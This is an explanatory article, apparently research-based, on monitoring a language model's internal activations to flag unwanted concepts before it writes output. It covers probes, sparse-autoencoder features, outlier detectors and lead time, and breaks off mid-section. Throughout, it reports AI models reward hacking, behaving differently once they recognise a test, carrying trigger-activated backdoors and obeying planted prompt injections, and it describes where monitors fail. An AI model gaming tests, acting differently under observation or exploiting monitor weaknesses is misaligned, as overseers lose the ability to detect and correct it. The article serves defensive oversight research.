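# Intervening on a flagged feature inside a language model before it produces output

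## What happens inside a model between reading a prompt and writing a word?

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots and agents both run on such models, and agents also use tools to browse the web, write code and run commands. Before each piece of text appears, the model computes many intermediate numbers. These carry information about what it is going to write, and sometimes about things it never writes. A monitor is a second, usually much smaller program that checks these numbers for signs of an unwanted or out-of-place concept, such as cheating on a test. If the monitor raises a flag, the system around the model can stop the model, withhold its text, request another check or alter the numbers while the model is still running.

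Developers want such checks because they cannot yet guarantee that an agent will behave as they intend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. The monitor is now commonly another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Checking the agent's internal numbers is a different method, and understanding what it can do requires knowing where those numbers come from.

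### From prompt to token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with an ID number. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each ID. In LLaMA 2-7B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, according to *Sangam* (2025), a paper on hardware for language models.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the model computes three more vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. This is how the list for the word "it" comes to include information about the noun it stands for. In the feed-forward step, a network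 processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's list rather than overwriting it, so every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that all the layers read from and add to. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

After the last layer the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and the process starts again. A whole answer is a chain of such picks. With $X$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the answer's token number $t$, its probability, in the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026), is

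$$P(Y|X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The model commits to its fifth token before it has any probabilities for the sixth. It does not follow that the activations at the fifth token hold nothing about the sixth, or about the twentieth.

Engineers divide this work into two phases, prefill and decoding, and *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains how they differ. During prefill, the model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel or in large chunks because they are all available at once. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, so the user experiences it as the pause before anything appears. Its attention work grows with the square of the prompt's length, according to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026). During decoding, the model writes the rest of the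 answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

To avoid repeating work, the model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed in a key-value cache and reuses them when it writes later tokens. Each layer keeps its own cache for each request, and the cache grows with every token. During decoding, the chip spends most of its time fetching the cache and the model's weights from memory, and comparatively little doing arithmetic.

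The model computes activations for the whole prompt before it writes any of its answer, so a monitor can score a request before there is a reply. Later tokens draw on the cached keys and values of earlier ones, so a concept that was active at one token can keep influencing the text long after that token. This can happen even if the token is deleted from the screen, because its entries remain in the cache.

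### Features, probes and steering

An activation, as a list of 4,096 numbers, means nothing to a human reader. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside language models, look in it for features, which are patterns that stand for recognisable concepts. A feature is usually a direction, defined by a fixed weight for each number in the list, and it is active to the extent that the activation points in that direction.

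*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one such direction. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task by a shortcut, such as stealing the answer key. The researchers found the direction by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. Then they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when the speed test runs, and another was about a machine-learning system that used a nearly imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later. Both passages are ordinary prose, not code, which is some reason to think that the direction represents gaming a measure in general and not a quirk of the original examples.

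Subtracting averages works when the researcher already has a concept in mind. When there is no such concept, a researcher can use a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that splits an activation into many features, few of them active at once, without needing a list of concepts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for finding unexpected things inside a model, but that someone who knows what to look for does better to build a dataset of examples.

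In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether the splitting is necessary. The usual argument for it is that a network's individual units, called neurons, each mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure is preliminary and depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. If it holds up, a feature may often be the output of a single neuron, and the word "usually" in the definition above may need revising.

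A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score for one property. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs in order to change what it writes. Nanda and colleagues describe an example of steering from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for that recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

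A monitor looks for an anomalous feature, one that is active when it should not be, because it is unwanted, out of place or statistically unusual.

### A flag in three numbers

Suppose that a model's activations had three entries instead of thousands. On texts about cheating they average (2, 2.5, 1), and on harmless texts (0.5, 0.5, 1). The difference between the averages is (1.5, 2, 0). Its length is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and dividing by the length gives a unit direction, that is, a direction of length one:

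$$d = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

Now the model processes a new token, and the layer that the monitor watches produces the activation $h = (2, 1, 3)$. The monitor computes the dot product of the two, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

$$h \cdot d = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0 = 2.0$$

Because $d$ has length one, this score measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of cheating. The largest entry of $h$, the 3, adds nothing to the score because cheating texts and harmless texts did not differ in that entry. If the developer has set the threshold at 1.5, the score of 2.0 exceeds it and the monitor raises a flag. A token with the activation (1, −0.5, 3) would score 0.2 and would not be flagged.

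The average cheating text scores 3.2 on this scale and the average harmless one 0.7, so $h$ lies almost exactly halfway between them. A threshold of 2.5 would not have flagged it. A flag means that the score crossed a threshold someone chose, and they had to decide which mistakes to accept when choosing it.

In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, but computing it takes little work compared with producing a token. One dot product in LLaMA 2-7B takes 4,096 multiplications, while the model uses about seven billion weights to produce a token.

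### Why read activations when there is text to read?

Text is easier to check than a model's internal computation, and many models now produce more of it by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring this reasoning, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile.

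A model may act on something that appears nowhere in its text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for such cases with a pair of models. One describes an activation in English, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Anthropic applied the method to a test in which Claude had the chance to blackmail someone and chose not to. Even where Claude's text expressed no suspicion of a test, the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Dubach in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, descriptions of that sort appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

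Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model "really" believes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes make plainly false claims about the prompt, though usually on the right theme. The better evidence is indirect: the descriptions mention testing more often on tests than on real traffic, and less often after researchers rewrite a test to be more realistic.

There is also evidence that the contents of an activation can affect text the model has yet to write. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the activation, and used that change to steer the model at that one token. When the steering was strong enough, the most common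 endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, so the activation at that token held part of the plan but perhaps not all of it.

The most relevant comparison for a monitor is Goodfire's. Its researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three agentic benchmarks. Their probes caught instances that monitors reading the chain of thought missed.

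Several developers expect models' text to reveal less and less of what happens in their activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards work that can help safety within months. One reason is a growing concern that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

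The Mythos result concerns an ability, and a model that can reason silently may not do so every time it misbehaves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its researchers measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in one. They called both measures imperfect proxies, but still expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. Taylor and colleagues, who track such properties in models before release, found that many were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The case for a second source of evidence is therefore fairly strong, but the declining usefulness of text doesn't show whether activations can supply that evidence reliably.

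### Before which output?

"Before the output" can refer to three different moments, and the time available differs enormously between them.

The shortest window for intervening is just before the software picks the next token. A model that writes 50 tokens a second spends 20 milliseconds on each. That is easily enough time to compute a dot product, but generally too little for a second language model to read the conversation, and always too little for a person. Steering has to happen in this window because it must change the activation before the model has finished using it.

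A system has more time to check text the model has already written if it holds the text, or keeps it from the user until the check finishes. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds to write, so a system that holds the whole answer has those eight seconds plus however long the user will wait. But many chat services show each token as it arrives. If the check runs two seconds behind, the user sees 100 tokens before the monitor can act. The amount of harmful output released by that point is called the exposure.

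An agent's actions allow the longest wait, because writing a command doesn't carry it out. If an agent writes a shell command, which is a text instruction to the operating system, to delete a folder, the folder remains until other software runs the command. That software can wait for seconds, for minutes, or until someone has looked at the command, but the task stalls in the meantime.

One flag can fall under all three. If the activation $h$ from the toy example came from the middle of a command to delete a test file, the system would have a few milliseconds to influence the next token and perhaps half a second to stop the model before it finished the command. Before running the command, the system could wait as long as the operator would tolerate.

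### Read, score, decide, act, release

The sequence is the same whichever moment the developer chooses. The monitor reads an activation, here $h$, and scores it, here at 2.0. The system then chooses a response, which may only require comparing the score with 1.5 or may involve a further check. It lets the model continue, stops it, holds the text or command, or steers the model. Then it releases any remaining output. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the middle of this sequence in general terms: detecting a concern can trigger automated safeguards or human review.

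A system may combine several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes at the bottom read and score activations, and the layers above them decide what to do. Those layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

The order of the last steps depends on where the monitor runs. An inline monitor is on the generation path and can stop the request, so the system can hold the output until the monitor returns a decision. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside generation without delaying it, so the user may have read the text, or the command may have run, before its flag arrives.

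## How does a monitor decide that a feature is anomalous?

The monitor in the toy example could score the activation $h$ because someone had already decided to look for cheating and collected texts about it. Developers also want to catch things they have no such texts for. The word "anomalous" covers three different situations.

A monitor watching a coding agent fix a date-handling bug might find an anomaly in three ways. If activation along the direction for cheating rises above its threshold when the agent opens the test file, the monitor has detected a known unwanted concept, which the developer wants flagged wherever it occurs. If a feature for elections becomes active while the agent edits the date code, the concept is harmless in itself but out of place, because nothing in the task gives a reason for it. If the whole activation lies far from anything the model produced during ten thousand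 earlier bug fixes, and no named feature accounts for the distance, the activation is statistically unusual, and the monitor can report only how unusual it is.

There is strong evidence that monitors can detect known unwanted concepts, including in long agent sessions. Detectors of statistical outliers work well on some tasks and fail on others. There is little evidence that monitors can detect an ordinary concept appearing where it doesn't belong, and most of it comes from experiments in which researchers planted the concept themselves.

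### From averages to probes

The cheating direction came from subtracting one average from another, which ignores how widely the texts vary around those averages. If harmless texts varied a lot in the second entry, many of them would reach 2.5 there. The difference-in-means direction would still give that entry its largest weight, 0.8, and the monitor would flag many harmless texts.

A linear probe learns its weights from individual examples. The developer labels each example 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, runs all of them through the model, and stores the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The probe computes

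$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ in small steps to reduce a penalty, which is $-\log p$ for an example labelled 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ for one labelled 0. A cheating text with $p = 0.9$ costs about 0.1, and one with $p = 0.1$ costs 2.3, so confident mistakes change the weights most. An entry that scatters widely among harmless texts tends to end up with a small weight, because a large one would cause expensive mistakes.

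Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested how much a more elaborate design improves detection. They trained a predictor on every layer of small open models, extracted the directions that mattered most to each predictor, and trained a final predictor on the scores from all the layers. Some of their predictors were nonlinear and could use several directions per layer. For detecting made-up facts in answers to questions, this raised accuracy only slightly on Llama-3.1-8B, from 92.8% with a linear probe on the best single layer to 93.8% with the best combination of layers.

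The difference was much larger when they reused the directions from question answering to detect made-up facts in general. The single-layer probe had an F1 score of 0.24, and the best combination had 0.72. F1 combines the share of bad cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. A linear probe can therefore do very well on material like its training data but poorly on material that is only slightly different.

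### Sparse-autoencoder features without token labels

A monitor that scores every token would seem to need a training label for every token. Those labels are expensive, and often a token has no right label. For example, a sentence that explains how to poison someone may be harmful as a whole without any one word being clearly the harmful one.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, got around this with a sparse autoencoder. Their monitor does not read the activations of the model that writes the text. It reads those of a safeguard model, a second language model that normally judges a text once it is complete. They start from conversations that carry a single label each, safe or unsafe. For every feature $j$ they record the highest value it reaches at any token of a conversation, since a few words may carry the whole risk. They then compare the two groups:

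$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of those highest values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. A feature that averages 4 on unsafe conversations and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, gets $s_j = 3/1.5 = 2$. Fang and colleagues typically keep the 32 features with the highest $s_j$. As each new token $y_t$ arrives, the monitor multiplies the current strength $v_j(y_t)$ of each feature by its $s_j$ and adds up the results:

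$$c_t = \sum_j s_j \, v_j(y_t)$$

If $c_t$ exceeds the threshold, the system stops the generation.

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 90.8 on three benchmarks of user prompts, compared with 84.4 for the best token-by-token safeguard trained on token labels. On three benchmarks of model responses, the averages were 84.3 and 77.0. Almost all of that lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the best safeguard of that type scored 63.7. NExT-Guard was about three points behind on BeaverTails and roughly level on Aegis2.0.

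People also marked where the harmful text began in 300 responses, and NExT-Guard's stops clustered around those points. Two safeguards with token-level training tended to stop before anything harmful had appeared, which suggests they were reacting to isolated words.

### Probes with a memory: the Iris Cyber Probe

An instruction to overwrite a database with random bytes may be maintenance or sabotage, depending on what came before it. The model's attention steps carry some of that context into the current activation, but not necessarily the part needed for monitoring. A probe can keep its own record by averaging its scores over the last few tokens, or by using a recurrent network, which updates a short list of numbers, called its state, at every token.

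Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a recurrent probe from the company Reflection AI. The Iris Cyber Probe watches the company's language model Beam-501B-A23B for harmful requests about hacking and for harmful help with them. At each token it reads 5,120 numbers, the residual stream as it enters layer 26 (counting from zero). It rescales them and compresses them into 64 features, which it has learned during training. The features go into a minGRU, a simple recurrent network whose state here has 128 numbers, all zero at the start of a conversation. Each number in the state follows the rule

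$$m_t = (1 - g_t)\, m_{t-1} + g_t\, c_t,$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is its old value. The network computes the candidate value $c_t$ and the gate $g_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token's features. With a gate of 0.01 the state keeps 99% of its old value, so a sign of trouble in an earlier message still has more than a third of its strength after a hundred unremarkable tokens. With a gate of 0.9 the new token almost replaces it. A final step turns the state into a harm score between 0 and 1, just as the linear probe does. The whole probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, against Beam's 501 billion.

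The choice of labels mattered as much as the network. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, a single label for the whole conversation would teach the probe that the refusal is harmful too. Alfano and colleagues therefore had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a language-model judge then answered a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. If the answers didn't settle whether the chunk was harmful, it received no label and served only as context. This produced just over a million labelled chunks for training.

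Each chunk has one label $y$ but many tokens, so the training penalty has to spread the label over them:

$$L = \sum_t \alpha_t \, \ell(s_t, y), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\eta}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the token's score before $\sigma$ is applied, and $\ell$ is the same penalty as for the linear probe. The weights $\alpha_t$ are larger for tokens with higher scores, and a smaller constant $\eta$ strengthens this effect. In a harmful chunk, training mostly raises the scores of tokens that already look suspicious, while in a harmless chunk it lowers the scores of the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm.

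To measure what chunk labels add, the researchers trained pairs of probes that differed only in whether the labels applied to chunks or whole conversations. They compared the probes by partial AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, counting only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless cases. On the scale they used, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chunk labels were better for picking out harmful requests in all three comparisons, scoring 0.900 against 0.641 in one of them. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, at 0.958 against 0.947.

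In the main test, each monitor used a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. At that rate, most flags would be false wherever misuse is rare. The text monitor was Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that received the cyber policy and judged one chunk at a time, with the preceding text as context.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
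|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 reading text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The probe scored 93.1% and Kimi K3 scored 72.7%. Part of that gap arose because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, but the probe stays ahead when both have the same false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged), with a partial AUROC of 0.884 against 0.781. The two were nearly level on whole conversations at this setting, so the probe's main advantage is in finding where the harm is. This matters for a system designed to stop one command and let the rest of the session continue.

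In one of the researchers' synthetic sessions, a user presents the destruction of a company's billing records as routine "offboarding". The probe did not flag the opening message, but it flagged both the request to overwrite the ledger and the agent's attempt to do it, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

Some forms of memory helped, but a probe that pooled earlier tokens with a fixed attention rule had a partial AUROC of 0.786, lower than the 0.835 of the probe with no memory.

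Some of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 may reflect agreement with the judge rather than better recognition of harm, because the probe learned from a million verdicts by the same judge that labelled the test. The judge also made mistakes. In harmful conversations, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, and many of those flagged chunks seemed harmful when the researchers read them.

The probe's lead also shrank on a test of isolated requests, 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless. The probe detected 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. At low false-positive rates, all three text monitors in the study did better than the probe on this test. This may be partly because the probe's memory has little to use when a request is isolated.

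### What does a flagged direction mean?

Training finds a direction that separates two sets of examples, and that direction can reflect any consistent difference between them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. A detector is supposed to flag the faulty reasoning, but it can score well by detecting only the name. The researchers replaced the two names with 32 and tested the detectors on names that were not used in training. With one model and one type of detector, performance improved on only one dataset and got much worse on many.

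The same worry applies to Goodfire's reward-hacking direction, because it came from simple synthetic code whose hacks might all share some superficial trait. The ordinary prose that activated it most strongly is fairly good evidence against this, and the researchers also associate the signal with cheating and avoiding detection.

The hacks in the study, by the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution verbatim from memory when the model had been told to solve the problem. Copied code can look just like honest work, which may help to explain why the probes detected cases that monitors of the written reasoning missed. Goodfire reports that the probes also generalized well beyond their training data. These results concern a signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is enough for a monitor, but they do not establish that the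 signal causes the hacking.

Lists of top-activating text can also be incomplete. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature whose published examples never include "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP. When the researchers inserted candidate words into short fixed templates, "endforeach" activated the feature more strongly than any other word they tried. Someone who read only the published list could easily have misnamed the feature.

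Retraining a sparse autoencoder might also produce different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared separate training runs on models in which a few massive activations account for most of the variation. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important in one run had no match in the other, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. There are many equally good ways to divide the massive activations into features, and each run finds a different one. Setting the massive-activation component aside before training raised the share of top features that the runs had in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the model. NExT-Guard ranks features by how well they separate safe from unsafe text, so it may not have the same problem.

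Single neurons may be easier to name. Cammarata estimates that most neurons have one main job, and Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) provides some support, finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

### Ordinary concepts in the wrong place

To flag the elections feature in the date code, a monitor needs to know how active that feature would normally be there. One way to write the score is

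$$r_j = v_j - \mathbb{E}[v_j \mid \text{context}],$$

the feature's strength minus its expected strength in contexts of this kind. A strength of 3 is unremarkable in a political news story, where the expected value might also be 3, and odd in date code, where it should be near 0.

It is hard to determine a feature's expected value. When Claude was writing a poem, its activations after "grab it" already represented "rabbit", a word that had not yet appeared, because the model was preparing a rhyme. A monitor that compared active features with the visible text would wrongly flag this feature. Planning and remembering both involve concepts that the text doesn't mention.

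Most of the evidence that such mismatches are detectable comes from experiments that plant a concept in the model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add the direction for a concept such as bread to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Naming the concept correctly is weak evidence of detection, because adding a "bread" direction in a late layer makes the model more likely to write "bread" anyway. A better test compares how often the model reports something unusual with and without an injection.

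Models sometimes detect anomalous features in their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as one possible explanation, that an internal mechanism responds when activations differ from what would be expected from the context. The model detected some concepts more readily than others, so such a mechanism may cover only certain directions.

How much a model reports also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it a document which argued that AI introspection is possible. False positives rose by only 0.6%. Without such prompting, the model denied the injection even though its residual stream contained clear signs of it. Those signs weakened in the final layers, but a probe on an earlier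 layer could perhaps read them directly. Still, a concept that researchers inject may be much easier to detect than one that arises on its own, and these experiments do not test a separate monitor on a working agent.

### Outliers without a name

A statistical detector needs only examples of normal behaviour. It measures how far a new activation lies from them, usually by the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied to language models:

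$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (x - \mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, or a list of scores derived from it, and $\mu$ is the average over the normal examples. $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries rise and fall together. Dividing by $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in entries that usually vary little, and to unusual combinations, such as one entry rising without another that normally rises with it.

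In the toy example harmless texts average (0.5, 0.5, 1). Suppose that the three entries vary independently, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. The formula then amounts to dividing each deviation by its standard deviation, squaring, adding up and taking the root. For $h = (2, 1, 3)$ this gives

$$D(h) = \sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.3,$$

while the average cheating text, (2, 2.5, 1), has a distance of only 2.5. The cheating direction ranked them the other way round, with 2.0 for $h$ and 3.2 for the average cheating text. Most of the distance of $h$ comes from its third entry, the 3 that the cheating direction ignored. It might be a danger that nobody has thought of, or it might only mean that the text is in Portuguese.

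In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a more precise test, which checks whether a model has produced an output for the normal reason. For example, a model might predict what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The test therefore depends on how the model handles an input, regardless of how unusual the input looks. The proposal needed a formal account of what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, which ARC did not yet have. Later experiments have mostly used statistical distances as a substitute.

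Johnston and colleagues tested many such substitutes on their Alice and Bob models. They fitted the detectors to easy questions in the Alice style and tested them on hard questions in both styles. On arithmetic, the best detectors were close to perfect. On city populations and text sentiment, the detectors for Llama 3.1 8B had average AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing, although that model had learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Switching detectors seldom helped, because those that relied on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. For example, the Mahalanobis results had a correlation of 0.99 with the results of counting sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on normal examples.

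Results have been better for attacks that disrupt the model's processing more visibly. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measures how much the activation at the prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next, and compares the pattern with those from 200 clean examples. The method was tested on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. On two of four models, under 1% of the attacks got through on average. However, the detector also flagged 12 to 16% of harmless inputs.

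The averages on the other two models were 1.3% and 4.2%, but those figures leave out one backdoored version of each, in which about 77% of attacks succeeded. In the case that Min and colleagues describe in most detail, the model showed backdoor-like behaviour even on clean inputs, so a detector that looks for unusual behaviour can't work there.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) compares outlier detectors fitted only to safe data with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. The safe data was drawn from about 206,000 examples per model, and the tests covered harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, one of the outlier detectors, the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91, and the probe had 0.97 to 0.99. At a 5% false-positive rate the difference was larger,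 with the distance catching 41 to 64% of the harmful cases and the probe 90 to 96%. Both methods read the activation at the last token of a finished response, so these results don't measure how well either would detect harm earlier.

Unfamiliar harmless text caused much more trouble. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of it when testing one of their own detectors, which groups safe examples into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster. On three of six models, the detector's AUROC fell below 0.5, so it tended to rank harmless cases as more suspicious than harmful ones. They then used labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data to rescale the scores within each cluster, which raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. This fix needs few labels, but it does require examples of harm, and part of the detector's original appeal was that it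 needed none.

An outlier can also help a developer find a concept worth naming. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On one of their two measures, prompts that triggered this behaviour lay about 204 standard deviations from the average for harmless prompts, and near misses about 4. Related prompts also score somewhat high, so a person reading the highest-scoring prompts can often guess the theme without knowing the trigger. The method audits a finished model rather than monitoring it in use, but a developer who learns the theme can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe.

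## How long before the output can the warning come?

Lead time is the number of tokens, or seconds, between a monitor's first reliable flag and the content it predicts. If a monitor raises a flag at the 40th token of an answer and the harmful part begins at the 90th, the lead time is 50 tokens, or one second for a model that writes 50 tokens a second. If the flag comes at the 100th token, the lead time is negative and the system can only limit exposure to the harmful content.

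A monitor can have a high AUROC at an early point and still not flag reliably there. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained probes to predict whether an agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output (prompt injection). One probe read the agent's activations just after the planted instruction arrived and had an AUROC of 0.92. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. A looser threshold would produce more flags but also more false alarms, so a lead time means little unless the threshold is known.

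### Warnings about the request and warnings about the answer

A monitor can warn earliest by flagging the request, before the model writes the first word of its reply. But the model may refuse, so a flagged request doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. A flag on what the model is about to write comes later, but it is better evidence that this particular answer will be harmful.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Sing Team at Ant Group, describes a probe that gives, at every token, one set of scores for the intent of the request and a separate score for the safety of the answer so far. The team argues that existing test sets can't show whether a monitor makes this distinction. Most of the harmful answers in them turn harmful near the start, so a monitor that reacts only to the request can still do well. Even when an answer turns harmful early, there is usually a little time for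 a warning. *Kelp* (2025), which presents a similar detector, reports that only 1.25% of samples had their first harmful word among the first ten tokens.

The Sing Team also tested whether the answer score can predict harm that the model has not yet written. They took 500 requests, each paired with an answer opening that annotators had marked as safe, and recorded the score at the opening's last token. The model then continued each opening eight times, and a separate safety model judged the results. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest scores and 12% on average.

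The score therefore gives some information about whether the continuation will be safe, though most continuations in the highest-scoring group were still safe. Part of that information may come from the request, which still influences the activations at the end of the opening. Of the 500 openings, 350 came from examples whose original answer was unsafe.

It is also possible to train a monitor for lead time directly. *AERIC* (2026) labels a token $t$ as positive if harm begins at token $o$ and

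$$0 \le o - t \le H,$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens that the monitor should look ahead. The full monitor combines the resulting score with evidence that the answer is supportive or cautious, and with a measure of how far the activations have drifted from the prompt in an unsafe direction. Its threshold allowed flags on at most 10% of safe examples in a calibration set. On two sets of harmful requests and two models, it flagged between 47% and 74% of the answers within their first 64 tokens.

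The monitor withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens per answer. This figure counts all the text that the user would otherwise have seen, harmful or not, so it doesn't measure how far ahead of harmful output the warning came. Every prompt in these tests was a harmful request, so some of the early flags may be reactions to the request.

### Predicting an overwrite before the command exists

A warning that a coding agent is about to ruin a file is early enough if it comes while the agent is still writing the command. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash* (Goodfire, September 2026), Sarfati tested whether a probe can give such a warning. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token. It worked as an agent on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 40 tool calls per episode.

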